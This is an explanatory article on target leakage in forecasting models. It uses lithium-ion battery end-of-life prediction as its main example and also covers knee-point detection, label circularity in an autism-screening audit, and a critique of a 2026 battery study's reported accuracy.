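# Target leakage in predictive models: how features computed from full trajectories inflate apparent accuracy

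## Forecasts, features and what may be known at the time

Target leakage occurs when a model's inputs carry information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of the forecast. A model with this fault scores well on old records, where the outcome has already happened, but in use it does much worse or cannot run at all because its inputs do not exist yet. The fault occurs wherever people train forecasting models on finished histories, such as those of worn-out batteries, discharged patients or decided court cases. Batteries are the clearest example because a battery's whole history is a table of numbers with an agreed end point.

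### One battery from first cycle to last

NASA's Prognostics Center of Excellence aged four small lithium-ion batteries at room temperature by repeatedly charging and discharging them. According to *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated research that includes these data, one of the batteries, B0005, completed 168 discharge cycles while its capacity (the charge it delivers in one discharge) fell from 1.86 ampere-hours (Ah) to 1.33 Ah. A battery's *trajectory* is its full sequence of measurements, from start to outcome, and its *degradation curve* is a plot of capacity against cycle number.

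*End of life* is, by convention, the first cycle at which capacity falls below a fixed threshold, usually 80% of the initial value, or 1.49 Ah for B0005. *A Multi-Task Targeted Learning Framework for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health* (2026) gives 70–80% of rated capacity as the typical range and uses 1.4 Ah for the NASA batteries, which is 70% of their rated 2 Ah. B0005 had dropped below both thresholds by its last recorded cycle. But if the threshold is 70% of its initial capacity of 1.86 Ah, or 1.30 Ah, the record stops before the battery reaches end of life.

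Suppose an engineer at cycle 40 wants to forecast when B0005 will wear out. The *target* is the quantity to forecast, here the end-of-life cycle, T. The *cutoff* is the moment of the forecast, cycle 40, and the *lead time* is the T − 40 cycles from the cutoff to the end of life. A *feature* is any number the engineer computes from the trajectory and feeds to the model, such as capacity at cycle 10 or the average loss per cycle between cycles 10 and 40. The *knee point*, the cycle at which slow capacity loss turns into fast loss, is also a feature, but at cycle 40 it may well still be in the future.

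An *early-stage forecaster* is a model that uses only measurements made up to an early cutoff. Severson, Attia and colleagues showed that such forecasting is possible in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, where they used data from the first 100 cycles to predict cycle life with a test error of 9.1%. The batteries had not begun to fade by cycle 100, when their median capacity was 0.2% above its starting value. They lasted from 150 to 2,300 cycles, so the forecasts were made 50 to 2,200 cycles ahead. Using only the first five cycles, the same team sorted batteries into two lifetime groups with 4.9% error.

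### How modellers keep score

A flexible model can memorise the cases it learns from, so its performance on them is poor evidence of how well it will predict new ones. Modellers therefore split their data into a *training set*, which the model learns from, and a *test set*, which they keep back for scoring. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026), for instance, uses 97 batteries from one public collection for training and holds out 42.

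For a numerical target the usual scores are RMSE (root mean squared error) and R². Write $y_i$ for the true life of test battery $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $\bar{y}$ for the average life of the $n$ test batteries. Then

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

RMSE is the typical size of an error, here in cycles. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average life for every battery scores 0. If four batteries last 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 cycles and each forecast misses by 50, RMSE is 50 and R² is 0.95. If the batteries instead last 650, 690, 710 and 750 cycles and each forecast still misses by 50, RMSE is still 50 but R² falls to −0.92.

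RMSE can also change while R² stays the same. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) estimates the current capacity of the four NASA batteries as a percentage of a nominal value. RMSE is 4.69% with a nominal value of 1.86 Ah and 4.36% with the manufacturer's 2.0 Ah, while R² is 0.7956 in both cases. The larger nominal value multiplies every true and estimated percentage, and therefore every error, by 1.86/2.0, which lowers RMSE without improving the model.

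When the target is a category, such as "wears out early", a common score is AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three early failures and four long-lived batteries make twelve such pairs, so a model that orders nine of them correctly has an AUC of 0.75. Random ranking averages 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) uses AUC to compare kinds of leakage, partly because it doesn't require choosing a cutoff between the categories.

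### Legitimate information

The standard definition of leakage comes from Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012), the extended version of a 2011 conference paper. They define it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends on the model's purpose. One of their conditions is that inputs must precede the target in time, which practitioners often call the "no time machine" rule.

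For a forecast with a fixed cutoff, that condition is too weak as it stands. B0005's capacity one cycle before end of life does precede end of life, and anyone who had that number could name the date almost exactly. The engineer at cycle 40 does not have it. Inputs have to precede the cutoff, and *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting student outcomes from the logs of course software, puts this stricter condition into symbols. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ be all the records of unit $i$, and $\tau(r)$ the time of record $r$. What is available at cutoff $t$ is

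$$\mathcal{R}_i^{(\le t)}=\{r\in\mathcal{R}_i : \tau(r)\le t\},$$

and a set of features is free of leakage only if some fixed function computes it from $\mathcal{R}_i^{(\le t)}$ alone. The order of work matters here. The modeller has to delete the later records first and compute afterwards. An average of B0005's capacity over its whole life has cycles 41 to 168 mixed into it, and no filter applied afterwards will get them out.

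The relevant time for a value is its *availability time*, when someone could first have read it, which may be later than the time it describes. Hospital diagnosis codes describe an admission but become final only after the patient has gone home, as *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out. A battery's end of life can also be confirmed late. One definition in *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* dates it to the first of three consecutive low readings. Nobody can confirm that date until the later readings are in, and the paper excludes those readings as inputs to a forecast made at the earlier inspection.

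A feature can be available at prediction time and still leak the outcome. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that clinical models need more nuance than the time-machine rule offers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model for predicting hypertension that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs among its features. That information would not exist for a new patient without a diagnosis. If the patient were already on the drugs, it would be available in time, but the prediction would be trivial because a doctor had already made the diagnosis.

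Kaufman and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. First, whoever collects the data tags each observation with the targets it may legitimately help to predict. The modeller then maintains what they call a *learn-predict separation*. Each example contains only inputs that are legitimate for its own target, and an observation is used for training only if it is also legitimate for the targets in the test set.

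### Two faults with one name

The remedy needs both conditions because "leakage" covers two faults. In a *contaminated split*, test cases influence the model's training. An *illegitimate feature* is an input that would not be available at the cutoff, however carefully the modeller has divided the data.

A contaminated split is easy to produce with battery data. If someone treats each of B0005's 168 cycles as a separate case and assigns them at random to training and test sets, cycle 80 may end up in the training set and cycle 81 in the test set. The model can then score well on cycle 81 because it was trained on the neighbouring cycle, even if the features are legitimate. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage in biomedical models, similarly notes that near-duplicate samples can make a test case artificially easy without encoding the outcome.

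The fix is to hold out whole batteries. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the general principle in their tutorial *Model validation in machine learning*: the unit held out must match whatever will be new when the model is used. They count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. Repeating a bad split many times does not help, because the scores may agree closely and still be too high.

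Holding out whole batteries does not correct for a feature that would be unavailable at prediction time. Suppose every battery in a collection reaches end of life about 100 cycles after its knee, give or take 10. A modeller trains on 97 batteries with the knee point as the only feature, and the model learns to add 100. On 42 batteries that were not used in training, its RMSE is about 10 cycles. However, the test batteries have also reached end of life, and the modeller took their knee points from their complete curves. The model cannot make a prediction for a battery at cycle 40 that has not reached its knee, because its only input is not yet known.

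In symbols, let $X_{\text{full}}$ be features from the complete trajectory, $X_t$ the features available at cutoff $t$, $Y$ the outcome, $f$ the model and $L$ the penalty for an error. The test set estimates the average penalty

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X_{\text{full}}))\big],$$

whereas the engineer will experience

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X_t))\big],$$

if $f$ can run on $X_t$ at all. Both averages are over new batteries, so a clean split does not close the gap between them. Adding test batteries only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Some researchers say openly that they are measuring the first quantity: Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, split their data by battery, compute knee point and curvature from complete trajectories for some analyses, and describe models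 with such features as an upper bound on predictive performance.

Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the 2012 definition, said in a Data Skeptic podcast interview, *Predictive Models on Random Data*, that the worst part of leakage is that the test set "has the exact same problem", so holding data out will not reveal it. One of Perlich's examples came from research at Amazon on which customers to target with jewellery offers. The model used each customer's total spending in every other category, and the model rated people who had spent nothing elsewhere as extremely likely to buy jewellery. The database contained only people who had bought something, so a customer with zeros everywhere else must have bought jewellery. Held-out customers came from the same database and fitted the pattern just as well. The solution was to use time stamps and predict jewellery purchases after a given date from purchases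 made up to that date.

Another of Perlich's cases has no obvious connection with time. In a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images, adding the patient's ID number improved the model by about 30%. The organisers had pooled patients from four sites, including a screening facility with little cancer and a treatment facility with a lot, and the site could be inferred from the ID number. Removing the number would not have fully fixed this, because each site's scanner produced different grey levels, which could also identify the site.

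### Where this sits among other kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three families with eight types between them. The battery examples below are illustrations.

| Family | What it could look like with batteries | Does holding out whole batteries cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | The modeller chooses the best features using all the batteries, then splits | Only if the split comes before every other step |
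| Illegitimate features | A forecast for cycle 100 uses the knee point from the complete curve | No |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Cycles of one battery fall on both sides of the split; or the test covers one manufacturer and the claim covers all | Yes for the shared battery, no for the manufacturer |

Target leakage belongs in the middle row. This is the only family without subtypes, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on knowledge of the particular problem. Kapoor and Narayanan instead ask researchers to justify their features on a form called a model info sheet. Their term "temporal leakage" can mislead, because it refers to a test set with data from before the training set, which they put in the wrong-distribution family. A knee point read off a finished curve also uses future data, but in their scheme it is an illegitimate feature.

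To gauge how common leakage is, the same paper compiled 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. It called this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews had examined only the papers' text, not their code. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* later reached 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews and critiques, and was last updated in May 2024. No newer count across fields seems to have replaced it, and *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) still cites the original 294.

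Neither total is a count of target leakage. Only seven of the 41 entries on the Princeton University list mention illegitimate features, and five of those seven also mention other faults. The largest, a review of attempts to predict court rulings, found problems in 156 of 171 papers, but the list does not break that number down by fault.

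## Why a summary of the whole curve contains the outcome

No instrument measures a battery's end of life directly. Researchers compute it from the degradation curve by a fixed rule. If $Q(n)$ is capacity at cycle $n$ as a share of its starting value, the 80% rule is

$$T=\min\{n : Q(n)<0.8\}.$$

Pregowska and Marynowicz apply this rule to the same capacity records in which they look for the knee. The knee is a *full-trajectory descriptor*, a feature that can only be computed from the complete trajectory, and so is any measure of how sharply the curve bends late in life. The input and target therefore summarize the same list of numbers, and a model may be able to calculate one from the other without learning anything about how batteries age.

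### A battery with two slopes

An invented battery makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its capacity starts at 1 and falls by $a=0.0001$ per cycle until the knee at cycle $k$, then by $b=0.001$ per cycle:

$$Q(n)=\begin{cases}1-an & n\le k\\ 1-ak-b(n-k) & n>k.\end{cases}$$

At the knee the battery has lost $ak$, which leaves $0.2-ak$ before capacity reaches 0.8. At the faster rate this takes another $(0.2-ak)/b$ cycles. Ignoring the one-cycle difference between reaching 0.8 and falling below it, end of life comes at

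$$T=k+\frac{0.2-ak}{b}=\Big(1-\frac{a}{b}\Big)k+\frac{0.2}{b}=0.9k+200.$$

| Knee, $k$ | Capacity at the knee | End of life, $T$ | Cycles from knee to end of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.96 | 560 | 160 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 920 | 120 |
| 1,200 | 0.88 | 1,280 | 80 |

Suppose a laboratory wears out equal numbers of these three kinds of battery and fits a linear regression of $T$ on $k$. The line has slope 0.9 and intercept 200, with an R² of 1 and an RMSE of 0. It works on new batteries too, and correctly predicts 740 for a knee at cycle 600, a value absent from the training data. But the line is just the formula above, which follows from the definition of end of life and the two slopes, and it can be used only once the knee is known.

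At cycle 300 nobody has it. Every battery's capacity is then 0.97, and the curves stay identical up to cycle 400, so no calculation on the capacity readings can separate a battery that will last 560 cycles from one that will last 1,280. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future*, gives the standard theorem for this situation: if the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome given the available information. Here that average is 920 cycles for every battery. The errors are 360 cycles one way, none, and 360 the other way, so

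$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{360^2+0^2+360^2}{3}}\approx 294,$$

and R² is 0. A larger training set or a cleverer algorithm would not improve on this.

By cycle 500 the batteries with a knee at 400 are down to 0.86, while the others are still at 0.95. The engineer can now give 560 as the end of life of the faded batteries. For the rest the best forecast is 1,100, halfway between 920 and 1,280, and it misses by 180 cycles either way. RMSE over all three kinds falls to about 147 and R² rises to 0.75. Noguer i Alonso also states the identity behind that figure, which splits the total variance into a part that the information resolves and a part that remains:

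$$\underbrace{86{,}400}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{64{,}800}_{\text{resolved by cycle 500}}+\underbrace{21{,}600}_{\text{remaining}}.$$

The resolved share is 64,800/86,400, or 0.75. Only batteries with 60 cycles left have an exact forecast, although a share of 0.75 looks like decent early forecasting.

After cycle 800 the second group bends as well, and the engineer can identify the third by elimination. This works only because there are three possible knees. If $k$ could take any value, a battery with its knee at 1,200 would look healthy until then, leaving only 80 cycles' warning.

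Capacity readings from real batteries can be almost as uninformative as those in the example. Attia, Bills and colleagues (2022), in *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories*, note that batteries with identical remaining capacity may have entirely different remaining lives. But the engineer in the example has only capacity readings, and real engineers can measure more. Severson and colleagues made useful forecasts before capacity had fallen at all, drawing much of the signal from the voltage measured during discharge. Attia and colleagues attribute that success largely to the type of ageing involved, which ordinary electrical measurements can detect. They list six processes that can lead to a knee, of which three, including the plating of metallic lithium on an electrode, are fairly easy to detect electrically. Others, such as the gradual exhaustion of an additive in the electrolyte,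 are not. Whether a knee is foreseeable at cycle 100 therefore depends partly on what the laboratory measures.

### The rule for a usable feature

A feature is usable at cutoff $t$ only if the measurements up to $t$ determine its value, so any two batteries with the same measurements up to $t$ must have the same value of the feature. The knee fails this test at cutoff 300 because batteries with knees at cycles 400 and 1,200 have identical records up to that point. Capacity at cycle 300 and the average loss between cycles 200 and 300 both pass.

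Probability theory has a standard notation for this. Let $\mathcal{F}_t$ be everything observable up to and including time $t$. These information sets only grow:

$$\mathcal{F}_s\subseteq\mathcal{F}_t \quad\text{whenever } s\le t.$$

Mathematicians call such a family a *filtration*, and call a quantity *adapted* if its value at each time depends only on the information available by then. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* states the same requirement in terms of data processing.

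Noguer i Alonso stresses that something is unpredictable only relative to some information set. In the two-slope example, end of life can be predicted perfectly from the complete curve, but no better than chance from the data before cycle 400. The R² of 1 and the R² of 0 are both correct, but only the second measures forecasting accuracy. Because extra information can never make the best possible forecast worse, adding features from after the cutoff tends to raise scores and rarely alarms the modeller.

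The name of a feature does not settle whether it is usable. Attia and colleagues use a simple smooth curve to study variation between batteries, with capacity in per cent equal to $100-e^{cn}$. It reaches 80% when $e^{cn}=20$, so

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{c},$$

which is 449 cycles for $c=1/150$. If a modeller fits $c$ to the complete curve, the feature is end of life in another form. If the modeller fits it to the first 100 cycles, it is legitimate at cutoff 100, and in principle it carries the same information, because these curves differ from the first cycle onwards. In practice the differences are tiny. Raising $c$ by 5% shortens the battery's life by 21 cycles but lowers capacity at cycle 100 by only 0.07 percentage points, which a little measurement noise would hide. Both versions could appear in a data table under the heading "decay rate", one with a near-perfect correlation with lifetime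 and the other with a modest one.

### Knees found afterwards and knees detected as they happen

When a feature is itself a date, a sharper test is whether that date is a *stopping time*. A date that depends on how events turn out is a stopping time if you can always tell from the information so far whether it has already arrived. In the notation above, $S$ is a stopping time if the event $S\le t$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_t$ for every $t$. For example, the day a share first reaches 100 dollars is a stopping time, but the day it reaches its highest price of the year is not, because nobody can rule out a higher price later.

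End of life is a stopping time if it is defined as the first cycle below the threshold. If the definition instead requires three consecutive low readings, the date of the third reading is a stopping time, but the date of the first is not.

The knee, as researchers usually find it, fails the test for the same reason as the year's highest price. Mathematically, it is the point of maximum curvature, and at cycle 400 a sharper bend may still come. Second derivatives of noisy data are also very unstable, so Attia and colleagues compare several practical substitutes. The Kneedle method draws a straight line from the beginning of the curve to end of life and picks the point on the curve furthest from it, so end of life is an explicit input. The Bacon-Watts method fits two intersecting lines to the whole curve, and the bisector method extrapolates from both early and late life. On one example battery,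 five methods agreed fairly well, putting the knee between cycles 365 and 391, but many of these methods need data from after the knee to find it.

Zhang, Altaf and Wik (2023), in *Battery Capacity Knee-Onset Identification and Early Prediction Using Degradation Curvature*, also object that methods that intersect two lines "need more or less the complete fade curve" and cannot run while a battery is in use. *A Transferable Physics-Informed Framework for Battery Degradation Diagnosis* (2025) likewise rules out online detection with methods that have this requirement. Zhang and colleagues use for comparison a version of Bacon-Watts that begins its search for the start of the knee 70% of the way through the record, so the calculation also uses the record's length.

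Pregowska and Marynowicz's rule is less obviously retrospective because, like a stopping time, it selects the earliest cycle at which curvature exceeds a set level. But they measure curvature on a smoothed version of the complete trajectory, and smoothing can let later readings affect the values at earlier cycles.

One method, which Attia and colleagues call quantile regression, can detect a knee as it happens. It learns a band of normal values from early-life voltage data, then checks later cycles for departures from that band. Zhang and colleagues describe the knee as the last of four consecutive cycles outside the band, so the method needs no readings from after the date it reports. They warn, however, that the knee it identifies varies with the amount of data available. A modeller who reruns the method on complete records may get different dates from those an operator would have seen,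 so the training table has to contain the dates as they stood at the cutoff.

Even a legitimate detector has to wait for the knee. Zhang and colleagues approximate curvature by comparing each smoothed reading with its two neighbours. For the two-slope battery this gives

$$Q(k-1)+Q(k+1)-2Q(k)=a-b=-0.0009$$

at the knee and zero everywhere else. The calculation needs the reading at cycle $k+1$, so a knee at 400 is undetectable before cycle 401. Noise adds to the delay. Suppose readings scatter by 0.005 and the engineer waits until capacity is three times that, or 0.015, below the original line. The gap grows by 0.0009 per cycle, so the wait is about 17 cycles. For a knee at 400, that leaves 143 cycles of warning before end of life; for a knee at 1,200, it leaves 63. Zhang and colleagues say that their own method works online "with some delay". It also assumes that the battery has a knee before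 the experiment ends, and at cycle 40 nobody can check that.

A stopping time $S$ can be used at any cutoff $t$ in the form $\min(S,t)$, which equals $S$ if the stopping time has arrived by the cutoff and $t$ otherwise. This lets the modeller keep the knee as a feature without using information from after the cutoff. At cutoff 500, and without noise, the two-slope batteries have values of 400, 500 and 500. A linear regression on these values forecasts 560, 1,100 and 1,100 cycles, with the RMSE of 147 found earlier.

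### Which descriptors determine the outcome

How closely a descriptor is tied to end of life is separate from how early its value becomes final. A feature can determine the outcome exactly but become final too late to predict it, and some features that are final at the first cycle are useless for prediction.

| Descriptor | Relation to end of life | When its value becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Record length | Equals $T$ if testing stops at end of life | When testing stops |
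| Knee with later slope | Together they determine $T$ if the early slope is known | After the knee, once the new slope is measurable |
| Knee alone | Determines $T$ if all batteries share the same slopes; otherwise correlated | After the knee |
| Late curvature | Correlated | After the knee |
| Initial capacity | Sometimes correlated | First cycle |

The simplest example is record length. Zhang and colleagues use 169 batteries that testers cycled until capacity reached 80%, so the number of rows in each file gives the battery's lifetime. They also use 22 batteries from Sandia National Laboratories, but testing of those continued past 80%, so the row count gives only an upper limit on lifetime.

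The knee alone doesn't determine $T$ if the slope after the knee varies. If half of each group in the two-slope example fades at 0.0005 per cycle after the knee instead of 0.001, the lifetimes in the three groups are 560 and 720, 920 and 1,040, and 1,280 and 1,360 cycles. A regression on the knee alone still has an R² of 0.95, with an RMSE of 62 cycles. Most of the differences in lifetime come from when the knee occurs, and little of the battery's life is left afterwards.

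Curvature at the knee, which is $a-b$, leaks the outcome when combined with the knee, although its R² on its own is only 0.04. Because $a$ is the same for every battery, the curvature gives $b$, and the knee and $b$ together determine $T$ exactly. Even a linear regression on the knee and the curvature reaches an R² of 0.997. A modeller who checks features one at a time and removes those with suspiciously high correlations would keep the curvature.

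The measured knee usually correlates strongly with battery lifetime, but the strength varies with the dataset and the method used to locate the knee. Attia and colleagues find an R² of 0.874 between knee and end of life for 303 batteries in 17 datasets. They selected only batteries with knees and note that many batteries reach 80% capacity without one, so deciding whether a battery belongs in the sample requires information from late in its life. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.99 for both the knee and its onset in their 169 batteries, but only about 0.71 in the 22 from Sandia. When they used the Bacon-Watts variant to locate the knees in those same 22 batteries, the correlations were below 0.2.

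Some of the Sandia batteries reached the knee only after end of life. The two-slope battery does the same if $k$ exceeds 2,000. Slow fading alone brings its capacity to 0.8 at cycle 2,000, so the later knee has no effect on $T$. How much can be learned about the outcome from a knee therefore depends on the batteries and the algorithm, but in every case the knee is absent from the data at an early cutoff.

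Initial capacity is available from the start, so any predictive value it has is real. Pregowska and Marynowicz find that it has a correlation of 0.658 with end of life, compared with 0.836 for the knee. But Attia and colleagues cite tests of 48 and 24 nominally identical batteries that found no correlation between capacity at the beginning and end of life. In the two-slope example, initial capacity is always 1, so it can't help predict the outcome.

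### When the inputs define the label

A label can also follow from the inputs by a rule when no future measurements are involved. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, audited two public datasets on which other researchers had trained autism-screening models and reported accuracies above 95%. Each record contains ten yes-or-no questionnaire items, a total score, some demographic facts and a label for autistic traits. The label is not a clinician's diagnosis. It comes from comparing the score with a threshold, and the score comes from the ten items. The audit writes such labels as

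$$y=g(X_R),$$

where $g$ is a fixed rule and $X_R$ the inputs it uses. End of life has the same form, with the 80% rule as $g$ and the capacity curve as $X_R$.

The rule is exact in the toddler dataset, where all 728 children with a score above 3 have a positive label and all 326 others have a negative one. The audit tried a threshold of 6 on the second dataset, which covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults. Nobody with a score below 6 has a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people with a score of 6 or more have a negative one.

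Ben Ammar and Karamti then merged the two datasets and trained models on three sets of inputs. The best models had an AUC of 1.000 with everything included. The best AUC was 0.946 without the score but with the questionnaire items, and 0.766 with only demographic facts and medical history (age, sex, jaundice at birth and autism in the family).

With the score included, several models made practically no errors on held-out records from the merged data, which is slightly puzzling given the 1,076 mismatches. The models must have found a better rule for the second dataset than the one the audit tabulated, possibly one with a higher threshold. If so, the label there may also follow exactly from the inputs, and the audit's description of it as approximate understates the leakage.

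Even the figure of 0.766 is too high. About 69% of the toddlers have positive labels, against roughly 30% in the other dataset, so a model can use age to infer which dataset a record came from, much as patient numbers identified the hospital in the breast cancer competition. AUC was 0.615 within the toddler dataset and 0.733 within the other. Without the age features, AUC on the merged data was 0.536, close to chance.

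Unlike the battery curve, a parent's answers to the questionnaire are available when a screening model would run, so they pass the usability rule. The prediction is still worthless, because anyone with the ten answers can add them up and apply the threshold. A useful model must therefore pass the usability rule and also predict something that the available inputs do not already determine by definition.

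Fixing the leakage does not necessarily require discarding the questionnaire. Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, tested models built on such items against clinicians' diagnoses. The items can fail to predict a diagnosis, so a good score on that test is informative.

Medical researchers have begun to call this fault circularity. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* gives the example of walking speed, grip strength and balance, which studies of physical decline use both as inputs and as criteria for the outcome. The overlap is less direct in *China-calibration-ready echocardiographic feature modeling for LVEF-derived dysfunction classification*, where the label is an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps per beat)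 below 50%. The inputs include changes in the chamber's outline, which are geometrically tied to that fraction. The model had an AUC of 0.996 and missed no positive case, which the paper attributes to "circular prediction".

A feature can fairly share a measurement with the outcome when it uses an earlier reading. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found many studies that used kidney laboratory values to predict whether a patient currently had the disease, even though doctors partly define and stage the disease by those values. The review accepts such models as automated classifiers but not as evidence of early prediction. It contrasts them with studies that took measurements at baseline and followed patients to a later onset. In those studies, the same laboratory test can be a fair input because a later reading decides the outcome.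 Capacity at cycle 40 is a fair input for B0005's end of life for the same reason.

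## A battery study in which R² rose from 0.81 to 0.99

In April 2026, Pregowska and Marynowicz of the Polish Academy of Sciences compared legitimate and leaking features on real batteries. A model that used only capacity readings from early cycles predicted remaining life with an RMSE of 2.05 cycles and an R² of 0.81. When they added descriptors of the complete degradation curve, RMSE fell to 0.15 and R² rose to 0.99.

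The paper attributes the increase to the added descriptors, which "implicitly encode end-of-life information", and therefore presents the second model as an *upper-bound reference model*, for comparison and not for use. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the two scores may come from different algorithms and some of the study's early models may also have had inputs that contained the outcome.

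### How they built the features

The study uses three public battery datasets: NASA's, Iowa State University's ISU-ILCC, and the University of Maryland's CALCE, which covers several cell shapes and chemistries. It also uses a database of material properties mined from the scientific literature, but only for background.

These collections record cycles differently, so Pregowska and Marynowicz converted them to a "harmonised" cycle index. They warn that one step on this index is not necessarily one physical charge and discharge. Under the usual 80% rule for end of life, the ISU-ILCC batteries last 14.6 harmonised cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4.

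The capacity readings are noisy and unevenly spaced, which makes slopes and bends hard to measure directly. The study therefore represents each curve with an *implicit neural representation*, a small neural network that takes a position on the curve as input and returns the capacity there. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(g_\theta(n_i)-Q_i\big)^2,$$

where $Q_i$ is the capacity measured at cycle $n_i$. The fitted curve is smooth, so its derivatives exist everywhere and give the curvature at any cycle:

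$$\kappa(n)=\frac{Q''(n)}{\big(1+Q'(n)^2\big)^{3/2}}.$$

The study does not give the curvature threshold that marks the knee. An optional last step adjusts the knee's date with more smoothing. Five network designs all reproduced capacity with an RMSE of about 0.065, on a scale where a new battery's capacity is 1. That error is about a third of the 0.2 drop that defines end of life, so the knee's position is quite uncertain.

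For the forecasts, Pregowska and Marynowicz trained a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network on the first 5, 10 or 20 cycles. They split the data by battery.

### What an error of 0.15 cycles implies

Lifetimes in the study are whole numbers of cycles. With an RMSE of 0.15, at most 9% of predictions can be wrong by half a cycle or more, because $0.15^2/0.5^2=0.09$. Rounding each prediction to the nearest whole number would therefore give the exact end-of-life cycle for at least 91% of the batteries. Batteries are not that predictable. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ISU-ILCC batteries, reports considerable variation in lifetime within groups of four batteries aged under identical conditions.

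The knee alone cannot account for this precision. Its correlation of 0.836 with end of life corresponds to an R² of 0.70, and a linear regression on the knee alone would have an RMSE of about 3.5 cycles, which is worse than the model with early capacity readings. A random forest might predict more accurately from the knee than a linear regression does, especially in combination with early capacity, but other descriptors probably account for much of the remaining precision. Pregowska and Marynowicz name the knee and late-stage curvature as examples and don't list the full set. Elsewhere they compute several others, including plateau length, the slope at the end of discharge and energy per cycle.

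One quantity that they compute would be enough by itself to complete the leak. They divide the knee cycle $k$ by the end-of-life cycle $T$ and study the ratio. Anyone with the knee and the ratio can recover the lifetime exactly:

$$\frac{k}{k/T}=T.$$

For example, if the knee is at cycle 12 and the ratio is 0.8, the battery lasted 15 cycles. The ratio's correlation with lifetime is only 0.24, and the paper dismisses it as a standalone predictor, so it would look harmless if features were checked one at a time. The ratio may have been among the model's inputs, but this is a guess. It would fit the result, because a random forest can only approximate division in small steps, which would leave errors slightly above zero.

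Some of the knees also come after end of life, which follows from the published averages. If every knee came at or before end of life, the product $k(T-k)$ would never be negative, and neither would its average. The reported means, standard deviations and correlation give

$$\mathbb{E}[k(T-k)]=\mathbb{E}[kT]-\mathbb{E}[k^2]\approx 245-265=-20.$$

(The knee figures cover 244 batteries and the lifetime figures cover 251, a difference probably too small to change the sign.) For those batteries, the knee reflects what happened after the event the model is supposed to forecast.

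The evidence for the correlation is also narrower than the study's summary suggests. The abstract describes three collections and more than 250 batteries, but the correlations and battery count for "all" datasets match those for ISU-ILCC to the last digit, so the NASA and CALCE batteries evidently contributed nothing. The abstract also gives a range of "Pearson 0.75–0.84", but the 0.75 is a Spearman rank correlation.

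### Two rows that may not be comparable

The comparison of feature sets is labelled as a test of random forests, but the early-only row has the same RMSE (2.05), mean absolute error (1.54) and R² (0.81) as the linear regression on five cycles in the study's main results. The random forest on five cycles did better, with an RMSE of 1.72 and an R² of 0.86. If someone copied the wrong row, the reported jump combines a change of features with a change of algorithm. Most of the improvement would remain if both sides used random forests. R² would rise from 0.86 instead of 0.81, and the error would shrink by a factor of 11 instead of 14.

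There is a second mismatch. RMSE and R² together determine how much the true outcomes vary, because the standard deviation of the outcomes equals

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

The implied standard deviation of the outcomes is 4.7 cycles for the early-only row and 1.5 for the row with all the descriptors. These should match, because both models should have been tested on the same outcomes. With a standard deviation of 4.7, an RMSE of 0.15 would mean an R² of 0.999. The study may have truncated 0.999 to 0.99, averaged R² and RMSE separately over several splits, or tested the models on different batteries. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

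### Early inputs that reach past end of life

A battery that lasts 14.6 cycles has fallen below the 80% threshold before cycle 20, so a forecast from the first 20 cycles is not an early one. The next table lists the study's forecasting scores and the share of batteries that would still be above the threshold at each cutoff. The shares come from the Weibull and lognormal lifetime distributions that Pregowska and Marynowicz fitted. Under the Weibull distribution, for instance, the share that survives beyond cycle $t$ is $\exp[-(t/16.5)^{2.35}]$.

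| Input | Cutoff as a share of mean life | Batteries not yet at end of life | Linear regression: RMSE, R² | Random forest: RMSE, R² | Neural network: RMSE, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 34% | 94–100% | 2.05, 0.81 | 1.72, 0.86 | 1.68, 0.87 |
| 10 cycles | 68% | 74–81% | 1.89, 0.84 | 1.51, 0.89 | 1.47, 0.90 |
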